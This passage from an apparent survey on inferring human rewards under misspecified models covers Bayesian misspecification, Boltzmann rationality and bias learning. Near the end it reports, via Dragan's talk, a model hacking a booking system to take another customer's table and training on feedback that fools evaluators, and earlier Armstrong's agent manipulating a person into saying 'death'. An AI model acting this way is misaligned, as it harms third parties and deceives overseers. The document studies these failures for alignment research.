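This is the average amount, per observation, by which the true frequencies out-predict the candidate. In the example it is 0.007 for "dislikes grass" and 0.131 for "doesn't care". After $t$ mornings the odds favoring "dislikes grass" are roughly $e^{t(0.131-0.007)}$, so any constant gap eventually produces near-certainty. For independent observations and a finite list, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a textbook, states that with probability one the posterior concentrates entirely on the candidates with the smallest divergence among those the prior doesn't rule out. The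 posterior therefore concentrates on the truth if it is on the list, since its divergence is zero, and on the closest wrong candidate otherwise.

The textbook works through a closer case, in which the candidates predict 80% and 50% but the true frequency is two thirds. The divergences are 0.049 and 0.057 (0.021 and 0.025 in the book, which uses base-10 logarithms), so the agent eventually becomes certain of the 80% candidate. But after 1,000 observations, there is still more than one chance in four that random variation has made the agent over 99% sure of the candidate it will later reject. If several candidates are equally close, the posterior may never settle, as Berk shows with an example. A confident posterior is therefore weak evidence that the agent has found even the best candidate on its list.

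Confidence can also grow while the fit gets worse. The same textbook describes an agent that considers two candidate probabilities for an outcome, $q$ and $1-q$, and then sees that outcome every time. If $q$ is 80% and the outcome occurs 50 times in a row, that run had a probability of only about 1 in 70,000 even under the better candidate. The run was far less likely under the other candidate, so the agent is now practically certain of the better one and still predicts a 20% chance that the next outcome will be different. Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with each other and doesn't test whether the best one fits the data well.

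An agent that acts has a further problem, because its actions affect what it observes. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends Berk's result to this case and finds that the posterior concentrates on candidates that are close to the truth on average over the actions the agent has been taking. The posterior can therefore concentrate on a candidate that is badly wrong about actions the agent never tries. The textbook's example is a researcher who works hard on a paper only when colleagues react well to it. She may come to believe that hard work would get half of her badly received papers accepted, when the true figure is a third. She never works hard on those papers, so she sees no evidence against this belief.

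### A prior that rules nothing out

Berk's theorem seems to suggest an obvious remedy, leaving nothing off the list. Russell takes roughly this position in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, where he says that absolute certainty about something incorrect "should never happen".

The list has to include the intended reward, or something close to it, and even a very long list can leave both out. There are infinitely many linear rewards over colour values, for example, and all of those that share Alice's other preferences are wrong about lava. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* shows that the posterior also gathers around the closest available candidates in models that need infinitely many parameters.

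The most ambitious way to make sure the list contains the intended reward is to include every reward that a computer program could calculate. Ray Solomonoff developed a prior like this for prediction in the 1960s. Each program $\ell$ bits long gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs start out more probable. If the intended reward takes $K$ bits to write, its weight is at least $2^{-K}$, so the agent's predictions can never fall more than $K$ bits behind those of an agent that knew the reward from the start, however much evidence arrives. This strong guarantee is the best argument for broad priors, and designers don't have to guess what people value to get it. The guarantee requires the designer model to be right, because a reward gives no predictions about Alice's behaviour without one.

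Computing this posterior exactly is impossible, because no general method can tell which programs will eventually produce an answer and which will run forever. Practical versions have to limit the length and running time of the programs, so every reward beyond the limit again gets zero probability. Ordinary inverse reward design already takes a lot of computation with far smaller lists of candidate rewards.

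Learning can also be slow. The answer to a yes-or-no question provides at most one bit of information on average. If the intended reward takes a million bits to write, and Alice answers 80 questions a day, she'll need about 34 years to supply them. This is probably the least serious difficulty for a very capable agent, because it can learn from richer evidence than yes-or-no answers, and many candidate rewards will lead to the same actions long before it has singled one out.

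Weighting candidates by simplicity isn't neutral, because the choice of programming language determines how long each program is. Greater capability doesn't help with that choice. Program lengths in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them, so with enough evidence the choice stops mattering for candidates that make different predictions, but it always matters for those that make the same predictions. Suppose that adding "lava: −100" to Alice's reward takes ten more bits than leaving lava out. The prior odds are then 1,024 to 1 in favour of indifference to lava, and training in a world without lava doesn't change them. If these are the only two candidates left, the expected penalty for crossing a metre of lava is about 0.1. A robot that maximises expected reward will therefore cross a metre of lava to avoid a metre of dirt, which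 has a reward of −1. In a language where any terrain the programmer doesn't mention is worth −100 by default, indifference would take the extra bits, and the same robot would avoid lava.

A very broad list also lets in rewards that fit people's behaviour for the wrong reasons. In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong describes an agent waiting for a person to tell it whether to produce cake or death. One reward that fits this arrangement makes cake good if she says "cake" and death good if she says "death". Death is easier to produce, so the agent tries to trick, force or bribe her into saying "death". Designers can't simply ban rewards that depend on what people say, because some are legitimate. For example, an operation may be good for a patient only if she consents. The cake-or-death reward is also a short program, so a preference for simple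 programs won't remove it.

Ryan Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had already argued that people can't count on getting a prior as complete as Russell's defence needs, though his examples are about agents that ignore instructions to shut down. He writes that the agent would have to be uncertain about "all things that could possibly matter", and that Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable, so people will have to use heuristics and approximations. He adds that these would have to be free of bugs and misunderstandings, and leave the agent able to learn whatever turns out to matter in every future situation where its values might go wrong.

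Russell is right that a prior shouldn't exclude the truth, and Carey's argument doesn't contradict that. But a programmer can't tell from this principle which rewards an approximation can safely leave out. To know that, she would need a fairly good idea of what the intended reward looks like, which is what she was hoping to infer.

### Noticing that no candidate fits

The alternative is to accept that the list will be incomplete and have the agent watch for signs of it. Andreea Bobu and colleagues built such a check in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Robots usually treat $\beta$, which measures how closely a person's actions follow her reward, as fixed. Bobu's team has the robot infer it together with the reward. The inferred $\beta$ is high when some candidate explains what the person does and low when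 none does, because her actions then look random under every candidate. When $\beta$ is low, the robot can stop and ask, or learn less from what it saw.

The team tested this with a seven-jointed robot arm that carries a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It included 19 ways of weighting them, all equally probable at first, and nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100. Twelve people guided the arm by hand. When they tried to protect the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations led the robot to the right weighting with high confidence. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a distance that wasn't one of the robot's features, its belief spread over all 19 weightings at the lowest values of $\beta$, as the team wanted.

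In a further study, 12 participants corrected the arm by pushing it while it moved. In two of the four tasks, the robot had no feature for what they were correcting. A standard robot learned something false from those pushes, such as a new preference about the height of the cup when the person only wanted it upright. The robot with the check had significantly lower regret on those tasks (p = 0.001), and the methods did not differ significantly on the other two. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the check. The check only kept the robot from learning something false, without teaching it what the participants wanted.

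These results are encouraging for small lists, but the same experiments show two ways the check fails. When the participants themselves started from a different position, some who were protecting their bodies also happened to keep the cup clear of the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. The robot made the opposite error when people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The right candidate was on the list, but it called for lowering the cup at once, and most people lowered it gradually. Single demonstrations looked like a poor fit as a result, and the robot needed all twelve to identify the goal clearly.

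Alice's lawn shows how a robot can mistake a gap in its list of rewards for carelessness. "Dislikes grass" predicts 80% dirt at $\beta = 1$, but Alice chooses dirt 75% of the time. A robot that can adjust $\beta$ finds that a value of 0.79 predicts exactly 75%, so it concludes that she dislikes grass and is slightly careless. If it looks only at how often she takes each route, watching her for more mornings won't reveal the mistake. The robot with colour values can't detect its problem here either, because its linear rewards can rank the target, dirt and grass as Alice does, and go wrong only on lava, which this lawn doesn't have.

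The check also depends on the robot describing people's actions correctly. Carey considers a safeguard proposed by Smitha Milli and colleagues, in which the robot obeys orders for a while, tests whether its model predicts them accurately, and acts on its own judgement only if the predictions are accurate. He imagines a robot whose model represents a good action and a bad action as the same action. The person keeps ordering the good action, and the robot records every order as the merged action, as it predicted. The robot therefore passes the test perfectly and then performs the bad action forever.

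How an agent responds when the check detects a problem matters as much as the detection. Bobu's team suggests that an assistive robot might dismiss corrections it can't explain and continue its task. That may be reasonable for a robot arm carrying a cup, but for an agent far more capable than its designers, a correction that fits none of its candidate rewards may be the most important information it receives. Asking for help would be much safer than continuing.

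The agent could also look for a better list. The team proposes switching to a richer set of candidates when confidence is low. This takes more data and computation, and the team warns that rebuilding the list around new evidence risks overfitting to the latest observations. A more capable agent has an advantage here. Given weather records, it could discover that Alice's grass mornings are the dry ones and add wetness as a feature, which a simple robot would never do. It would still need a rule for generating new features and a prior over the rewards they make possible, and people would have to write that rule too or choose the process that produces it.

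## The model of how designers make mistakes

Even if the intended reward is on the list, the agent may not find it, because its model of the designer can be wrong too. Most work on reward inference uses the same designer model, which fits some kinds of mistake much better than others.

### What the standard formula assumes

Researchers call the assumption *Boltzmann rationality*, after a formula from physics. A person choosing from a set of options $C$ picks option $i$ with probability

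$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\beta r(i)}}{\sum_{j\in C}e^{\beta r(j)}}$$

where $r$ is the reward of an option. The likelihood in inverse reward design is this formula with proxies as the options. With two options, only the gap between their rewards matters. At $\beta=1$, a person picks the worse one 27% of the time if the gap is 1 point, 12% if it is 2 points and 0.03% if it is 8. As *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) notes, this captures something real, since people do make more mistakes when two options are close.

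The same probabilities arise if a person knows exactly what each option is worth to her, adds a random disturbance to each value, and picks the highest total. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets out the standard model of human feedback on language models this way, with each disturbance drawn independently from the same distribution. Mistakes then happen only by chance. They are not biased towards any particular kind of consequence, making a mistake once doesn't make it more likely next time, and mistakes that lose a lot of value are rare.

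That describes a slip of the hand reasonably well, but it describes forgetting poorly. A designer who doesn't think about noise today probably won't think about it tomorrow, and she won't remember it any sooner even if the neighbours suffer more.

### More evidence, more confidence, wrong reward

Suppose Alice writes a separate proxy reward for a robot in each of several gardens. Every garden has a 4-metre route under a neighbour's bedroom window and a 6-metre route that avoids it. The robot loses 1 point per metre. If Alice thought about the noise, she would subtract another 3 points for passing the window, so the longer route is better by her own standards (−6 against −7). But she never thinks about noise when she writes rewards, so the robot goes under the window in every garden.

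The robot considers two candidates, the intended reward and one that ignores noise, and gives each a prior probability of one half. At $\beta=1$, a designer who doesn't mind noise would write such a proxy 88% of the time, and one who does would write it 27% of the time. Each such proxy therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong candidate by about 3.3. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for an Alice who would set the penalty for noise at 10 points.

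| Proxies seen | Probability of "doesn't mind noise" (true cost 3) | Probability of "doesn't mind noise" (true cost 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 77% | 99.96% |
| 2 | 91% | over 99.9999% |
| 5 | 99.7% | over 99.9999% |
| 10 | 99.9993% | over 99.9999% |

Alice has one blind spot, which affected all ten proxies, but the robot counts them as ten independent choices. Ten independent mistakes in the same direction would be very unlikely. The last column is worse because the formula gives a lower probability to mistakes that Alice would consider more serious. If she would hate the consequence she forgot, the robot is therefore quicker to rule out the possibility that she minds it at all.

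Trusting Alice less only delays the result. At $\beta=0.1$, the robot needs 32 proxies instead of 4 to become 99% sure of the wrong reward. Inferring $\beta$ from her choices, as Bobu's robot arm did, doesn't help either, because the wrong reward explains every proxy she wrote and the robot concludes that she is unusually reliable.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about demonstrators who are slightly mistaken about their objective. If the learner's only error is the noise level it assumes, the inferred reward is rescaled. If the demonstrator's behaviour fits a reward slightly different from the intended one, the learned reward has the same shortfall as the demonstrator, and "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias."

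Some researchers have recently tried to make the learner trust people less where they are biased. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes to vary $\beta$ with the responses a person is judging, rather than using one value throughout. For Alice, $\beta$ would have to be close to zero wherever noise matters. That would stop the false inference, but someone would have to know that noise is her blind spot. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies a learner whose human feedback is systematically biased in some contexts, and derives a performance guarantee for a learner that has an oracle to flag those contexts. That learner can concentrate its questions on the flagged contexts, but Alice's robot has no such oracle.

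### Good predictions from the wrong values

Testing a designer model's predictions can fail to reveal that the model is bad. *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, 2017) explains why. Nobody ever observes a person's values directly, and an algorithm trained to predict her actions can often get them right with the wrong values.

They imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that models her as enjoying boring tasks predicts her behavior correctly 99% of the time. A system with a perfect model of her goal is right every time, but a few minor errors in that model could lower its accuracy below 99%.

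Bayesian inference has the same problem. Suppose the "enjoys boring tasks" hypothesis gives her a 99% chance of working each day, and so only a 1% chance of doing what she did on day 100. The probability of everything she did is then $0.99^{99}\times 0.01$, or about 0.0037. Suppose the hypothesis with the right goal gives what she did on day 100 a probability of 1, but overestimates how often she takes a day off, giving her a 90% chance of working on each earlier day. Under this hypothesis, the probability is $0.9^{99}$, or about 0.00003. Her behavior therefore favors the wrong values by 125 to 1 because of a mistake about days off. If the hypothesis with the right goal also gave her a 99% chance of working on each earlier day, her behavior would favor the right goal by 100 to 1.

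The wrong hypothesis predicts what she will do tomorrow nearly as well as the right one, but an agent that relies on it to act on her behalf might find her a lifetime of boring tasks.

Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a person who has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work and leaves it until the last day. One model assumed she was optimal apart from random noise, so it could not represent procrastination. After she had put the work off for six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about finishing. When she did finish, noise became its explanation for the whole sequence, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had started. Another model could represent procrastination because it allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to overweight immediate costs and rewards. It never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

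They discuss the objection that, in a real version of the 100-day example, the way someone studies would show that she is working towards an exam, so the right explanation should predict the details better. They call this reasonable, but warn that similar expectations have been wrong before. Linguists had good reasons to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet language models that ignored it predicted the next word better than models built around it.

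A system can also misread what a person wants if it is wrong about what she knows. If she walks to a café that has already closed, a system that assumes she knew it was closed would infer that she wanted a walk. If she keeps forgetting her password, the system may infer that she wants to keep resetting it.

### Which departures are harmless

An imperfect model of the designer can still be useful, depending on its errors. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out which errors are tolerable for the three most common models. They suppose that the learner assumes one model while the person behaves according to another. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward that would produce the observed behaviour if the assumed model were correct. Skalse and Abate ask whether that reward has the same best policies (complete rules for acting) as the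 intended one and, more demandingly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Departures that preserve the best policies | Departures that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | None | None (the ranking can't be recovered even if the model is right) |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if she takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often in every situation | Only a wrong β |
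| Maximum causal entropy (she values reward plus unpredictability) | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on unpredictability |

Assuming perfect optimality works worst because it gives the learner no way to interpret a mistake. Under Boltzmann rationality, mistakes are informative because how often a person picks the second-best option shows how close it is in value to the best.

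The Boltzmann row allows more kinds of error than the garden example might suggest. Errors needn't be random or independent, as long as the best action is still the most common one in every situation. Alice doesn't meet this condition because she chooses the worse route every time. If she forgot the noise in only 40% of gardens, a robot with unlimited data and a full range of possible noise penalties would correctly infer that the longer route is better. But at $\beta=1$ it would put the noise penalty at 2.4 points instead of 3. In a new garden where the quiet route is 2.5 metres longer, it would go under the window, against her wishes. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that none of the standard models guarantees that the learned reward will still make the right policies optimal once the effects of actions change, even if the model of the person is exactly right.

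A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures the size of the errors. It defines a distance between two rewards that is 0 if they rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A wrong positive value of $\beta$ still does no harm by this measure, but almost any other misspecification can.

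One theorem covers any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including Boltzmann rationality. If the learner allows for all rewards of a given size, no bound on the error in the observed behaviour, however small, guarantees a distance below 1. For example, if Alice takes the dirt route 50.1% of the time and the robot's estimate is 49.9%, the robot infers that she prefers grass, and its ranking is backwards. This error may matter a lot to Alice. Her choices reveal only the product of $\beta$ and the reward, so she may be nearly indifferent, or she may care a great deal and make many mistakes.

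The other theorems concern the *discount rate*, the factor by which a person values a reward less for each step she has to wait, and the *dynamics*, which describe what each action leads to. If the learner is even slightly wrong about either, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which two rewards are almost unrelated. This can happen when a reward has large terms that cancel. Suppose entering a room earns 990 points and leaving it one step later loses 1,000. At a discount rate of 0.99, the visit is worth $990-0.99\times1000=0$. At 0.98 it is worth 10, so a small change in the discount rate can turn indifference into a strong preference.

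The best reply to these theorems is that few people are likely to have values built from enormous terms that nearly cancel. Skalse and Abate themselves suggest that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid some of the negative results. In Bayesian terms, a good prior could give very little probability to rewards with such terms. The agent would then depend on its prior to make up for flaws in its designer model.

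### When a small error does limited damage

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, though they also present a worst case. They show that when actions are continuous, for any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible human who differs from the model by as little as one likes, yet whose intended reward is very far from the inferred one. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She prefers numbers near 0 but wildly overestimates the value of a tiny interval around 1, so she picks 1, and the robot concludes that she likes high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider this case contrived and unlikely in practice, because the person's error has to fall exactly where the data happen to be.

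Their main theorem gives conditions under which the damage is limited. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters of the intended reward, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the person's actual behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ the behaviour that the model predicts. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

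where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the average on the right is over the situations $s$ that the person encounters. Halving the model's error halves this limit on the reward error.

The theorem assumes that the data identify a single reward, and that the learner picks the best-fitting reward rather than computing a posterior. It also requires *strong log-concavity*, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards at a rate of at least $c$ as the reward parameters change. Roughly, once an action starts to become less likely as a parameter rises, it can't become more likely again as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates this condition, because going up is best when the parameter is low or high but not in between.

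They tested the relationship on simulated people who underestimated how often a robot slips, who cared too much about the near future, or who were still learning the task. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the assumed model more like the real players, the error in the inferred reward shrank, with no sign of a sudden failure. These results are encouraging, but in each experiment the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. The model also assumed that the players' way of playing didn't change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modelling human errors generally make this assumption, even though people improve with practice.

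Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues measure success, because two rewards can have nearly identical parameters and still rank every policy in opposite orders. This happens, for example, when one is a tiny positive multiple of a reward and the other is a tiny negative multiple of the same reward. They add that real data seldom single out one reward. In Lavaland, training reveals nothing about the weight on lava, so the curve is flat in that direction, $c$ is zero and the theorem provides no limit.

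The theorem doesn't help the garden robot either, because failing to model Alice's forgetting is a large error. The formula gave each of her proxies a probability of 27%, and she wrote such a proxy every time, so the divergence is $\ln(1/0.27)$, or about 1.3. If noise really subtracts 10 points, the divergence is 8. The theorem is therefore a good reason to improve models of how designers fail, but a weak defence of the standard formula. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the bound when its conditions don't hold could lead someone to a catastrophically bad inference without their knowing it.

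### Options the designer never considered

The sum in the Boltzmann formula runs over everything the person could have chosen, and the robot has to guess what that includes. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, larger packet infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

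In simulations, people demonstrated routes through grids with lava while the robot made various wrong assumptions about which routes were available. Some errors were harmless on average. If a person would choose the same route from her actual options as from the set the robot assumed, and the robot is as likely to overestimate her options as to underestimate them, the gains and losses cancel exactly. The worst results came when the best route was only in the robot's set and the person had other routes that the set left out. Regret then averaged 2.06 and reached 24.7, compared with an average of 0.23 when the robot's set included all her routes. In one such case, the person had two terrible routes and took the one with slightly less lava. Every alternative in the robot's set was shorter and safer, so the robot inferred that she wanted long routes through lava.

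Freedman and colleagues tested only demonstrations, but they mention proxy rewards as another kind of feedback with a hidden choice set. In inverse reward design, the choice set is the set of proxies that the normalising constant $\tilde Z$ is computed over, so in the gardens the robot assumes Alice considered and rejected a proxy that avoids the window.

If the robot knew that she had considered only proxies based on distance, all of which lead to the shorter route, her choice would be certain under each candidate, so the posterior would stay at 50% however many proxies she wrote. The robot would be right to learn nothing about noise from her, because she never expressed a view on it.

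The paper suggests assuming that the person considered more options than she did, rather than fewer. This works well when the best option is among those she considered, but if she forgot it, it isn't. In a separate test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot assumed a larger set containing both kinds of route, and its inference was very poor.

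Greater capability could make this problem worse. An agent far smarter than Alice can think of more proxies, including ones that mention consequences she has never heard of. If it assumes she might have written any of them, it will interpret her ignorance of each consequence as a decision not to care about it.

### What a full posterior protects against

Anca Dragan gives a qualified defence of uncertainty in her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024). Dragan works on AI safety at Google DeepMind and co-wrote several of these papers. She argues that a learner should keep a full distribution over rewards instead of settling on one best estimate. If people like answers that happen to contain emojis, the data may fit either a liking for emojis or a liking for something else the answers share. A learner that keeps both explanations has a reason not to fill every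 answer with emojis. The inferring robot in Lavaland did the same with its two terrain sensors.

She adds that this doesn't help with systematically biased feedback, from which a learner will infer "very bad, wrong things anyways". An accidental correlation leaves several candidates with similar probabilities, so the agent remains uncertain which is right. Bias lowers the probability of the right candidate, as it did in the gardens, and after ten proxies the robot has almost no uncertainty left to make it careful.

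Dragan's examples come from systems that learn from people's approval. In one, a user asks an AI model for a table at a full restaurant. The model hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees only the reservation and gives a thumbs up. Dragan also describes a study of tasks with a known correct reward, where training on human feedback made the results worse but made them look better to the evaluators. A more capable system may be better at finding outputs that fool its evaluators, in which case the evaluators' errors would become more frequent and more alike.

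The agent could also be uncertain about the designer model. Suppose Alice's robot gives a 10% prior to the possibility that she minds noise but always forgets it, and splits the remaining 90% equally between the two original candidates. The new hypothesis predicts her proxies exactly as well as "doesn't mind noise" does, so "doesn't mind" stays favoured over it by 4.5 to 1. However many proxies she writes, the probability that she minds never falls below 18%. That is much safer than 0.0007%, but the 18% comes entirely from the prior, which includes the new hypothesis only because someone thought to list forgetting noise among the mistakes Alice might make.

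## Whether the designer model can be learned from behaviour

Alice's robot could consider the possibility that she minds noise but always forgets it, but only because someone had listed that mistake. Nobody is likely to list every mistake people make, so researchers have asked whether an agent could learn from people's behaviour both what they want and how they err.

### One choice, several explanations

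Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$. $R$ is her reward, and $p$ is her *planner*, which covers everything that turns a reward into behaviour, including her biases and slips. Together they produce her policy $\pi$, or what she would do in every situation:

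$$\pi = p(R)$$

The agent knows a person's policy $\pi$ and has to recover their reward $R$. According to the theorem, for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. To prove this, choose a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy. Anything a person does is therefore compatible with any reward.

Rohin Shah gives a two-option example in the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), a podcast interview. Someone offers him an apple or an orange, and he takes the apple. With numbers added, here are three of the pairs that explain his choice:

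| Reward (apple, orange) | Planner | Predicted choice | What a robot optimising this reward would bring him |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1 | Takes the option with the highest reward | Apple | Apple |
| −1, +1 | Takes the option with the lowest reward | Apple | Orange |
| 0, 0 | Takes the apple whatever the reward | Apple | Either |

All three pairs predict the apple with certainty, so watching him choose a thousand more times would leave their relative odds the same as in the prior. The standard formula has the same weakness because it depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the reward. Reversing the sign of both changes none of its predictions, so a robot that infers $\beta$ from behaviour can't learn whether $\beta$ is positive.

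Other ambiguities in reward inference are milder. Adding a constant to a reward or doubling it doesn't change which behaviour is best, and observing an optimal person in enough different environments resolves most of the rest. More observation doesn't resolve this one, because the theorem already assumes that the agent knows what the person would do in every situation. The theorem therefore still applies to an agent far smarter than its designers, which might predict them almost perfectly.

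Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever the agent does, there is a compatible reward under which it loses at least half the largest possible amount. In the fruit example, the largest loss is 2 points, from bringing the fruit worth −1 instead of the one worth +1. An agent that chooses by coin toss loses 1 point on average whichever fruit he prefers, and no other policy has a better worst case.

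### Why simplicity doesn't help

Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually deal with this by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the same preference fails here. They measure simplicity by program length, as Solomonoff's prior does.

Suppose the shortest program for Alice's policy takes a million bits. No compatible pair can be much shorter, because applying the planner to the reward gives back the policy. But some absurd pairs are hardly any longer:

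- A planner that always outputs her policy, with a reward of zero for everything.
- A planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever she would do and 0 for anything else.
- A planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever she would do and 0 for anything else.

An agent that believed one of the absurd pairs of designer model and reward function would be indifferent to everything, think that Alice never makes mistakes, or think that she always does the worst possible thing. Suppose her policy takes 1,000,000 bits to describe and each absurd pair takes 100 bits more. A sensible pair also has to record which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. If it takes 1,000 bits more than the policy, a prior that halves the probability for every extra bit makes each absurd pair about $10^{271}$ times as probable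 as the sensible one.

Even if an agent could rule out these absurd pairs, it would still have to rule out the sensible pair's mirror image, in which the reward's sign is reversed and the planner reverses it back. The two programs differ in length by only a few bits, and the sensible pair isn't reliably the shorter one. In a programming language whose built-in search looks for the lowest number, as many optimisation libraries do, the mirror image could be shorter.

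These results hold in any language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that a sensible pair needs many extra bits. Their evidence is that judgements about rationality contain a lot of detail that varies between people. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to include such differences. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and changing the order of questions can change what a person says she values. This evidence doesn't measure the number of bits, but it makes a very short rule for separating values from mistakes look unlikely. Neither penalising slow programs nor requiring the planner and the reward to be equally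 complex removes the problem.

A defender of simplicity could reply that the agent could look for Alice's values inside a short program for her behaviour, which would probably contain them because they help cause that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player who holds a very strong hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is acting as if his hand is even stronger. She may want money and be relying on the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be relying on his confidence. If her decision procedure uses only the cards, she wants money. But an observer can check that only by knowing which part of the procedure stands for the cards. Nothing in a human brain has a label, so the agent would need further assumptions to interpret it.

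### Predicting people and improving on them

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem. He imagines an agent with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The agent must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the *easy goal inference problem* because it removes every practical obstacle, and he considers it far from solved.

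Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate. A perfectly accurate model of a city planner would predict every street she would draw, including those in the wrong place. An agent that used it to design a city would copy her mistakes. To do better, the agent would have to know which streets were mistakes. It can't learn this from prediction errors, because a model that treats a street as a mistake predicts the same drawing as one that treats it as a preference. Christiano considers the error model the main part of the problem rather than an afterthought.

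The standard formula contains an error model, and an agent that uses it can outperform a person by avoiding her random mistakes. Christiano accepts that this works in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple error model is roughly right. He doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that science will simply discover the right error model, because he thinks the most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimising is something like "reproductive success".

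His argument is especially troubling for very capable agents. He expects ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictors of human behaviour, but people want capable agents mainly for decisions they can't make well themselves. In those decisions, an agent has to depart from what people would do, so it relies most on its error model.

### An attempt to learn the biases

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a neural network could learn the planner together with the reward. Because of the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that the agent knows the person's reward in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

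The experiments used simulated people in random 14-by-14 mazes with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly. Others gave too much weight to immediate rewards, looked only a few steps ahead, or were overconfident or underconfident that their moves would succeed. Each type also had a version with random errors, making twelve types in all. The learner received 8,000 demonstrations from each type.

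In one method, the researchers gave the learner the rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations. The learner trained the planner network on those, then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. In the other method, which provided no rewards, the researchers first trained the planner network to imitate optimal behaviour in simulated mazes, then had the learner adjust the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. They scored each method by planning perfectly with the inferred reward and measuring how much of the true reward this earned.

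| Method | Share of the maximum reward, averaged over the twelve types |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn both, with no such start | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming a fixed model when every method used the same kind of network. The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. Without the optimal start, the learner predicted moves better but inferred a nearly worthless reward. For the perfect planners, it predicted 72.4% of moves in mazes with rearranged walls, compared with 63.6% for the version with the optimal start, so choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would have selected the worse reward.

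The network was also an imprecise planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning algorithm, the reward inferred from perfect planners earned 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the learned versions. They conclude that the loss from imprecise planning far outweighs the benefit of learning biases. Their detailed results support this for simulated people who made no random errors. But for simulated people who were optimal apart from random errors, the exact planner earned only 8.7%, while learning from known rewards earned 91.4%.

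The experiment is a useful proof of concept, but it used only simulated people, each of whom had the same bias in every maze. Shah has since become less interested in this line of work. In a 2020 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said he was not at all convinced that the paper would matter for aligning advanced AI.

### How much the weak assumptions assume

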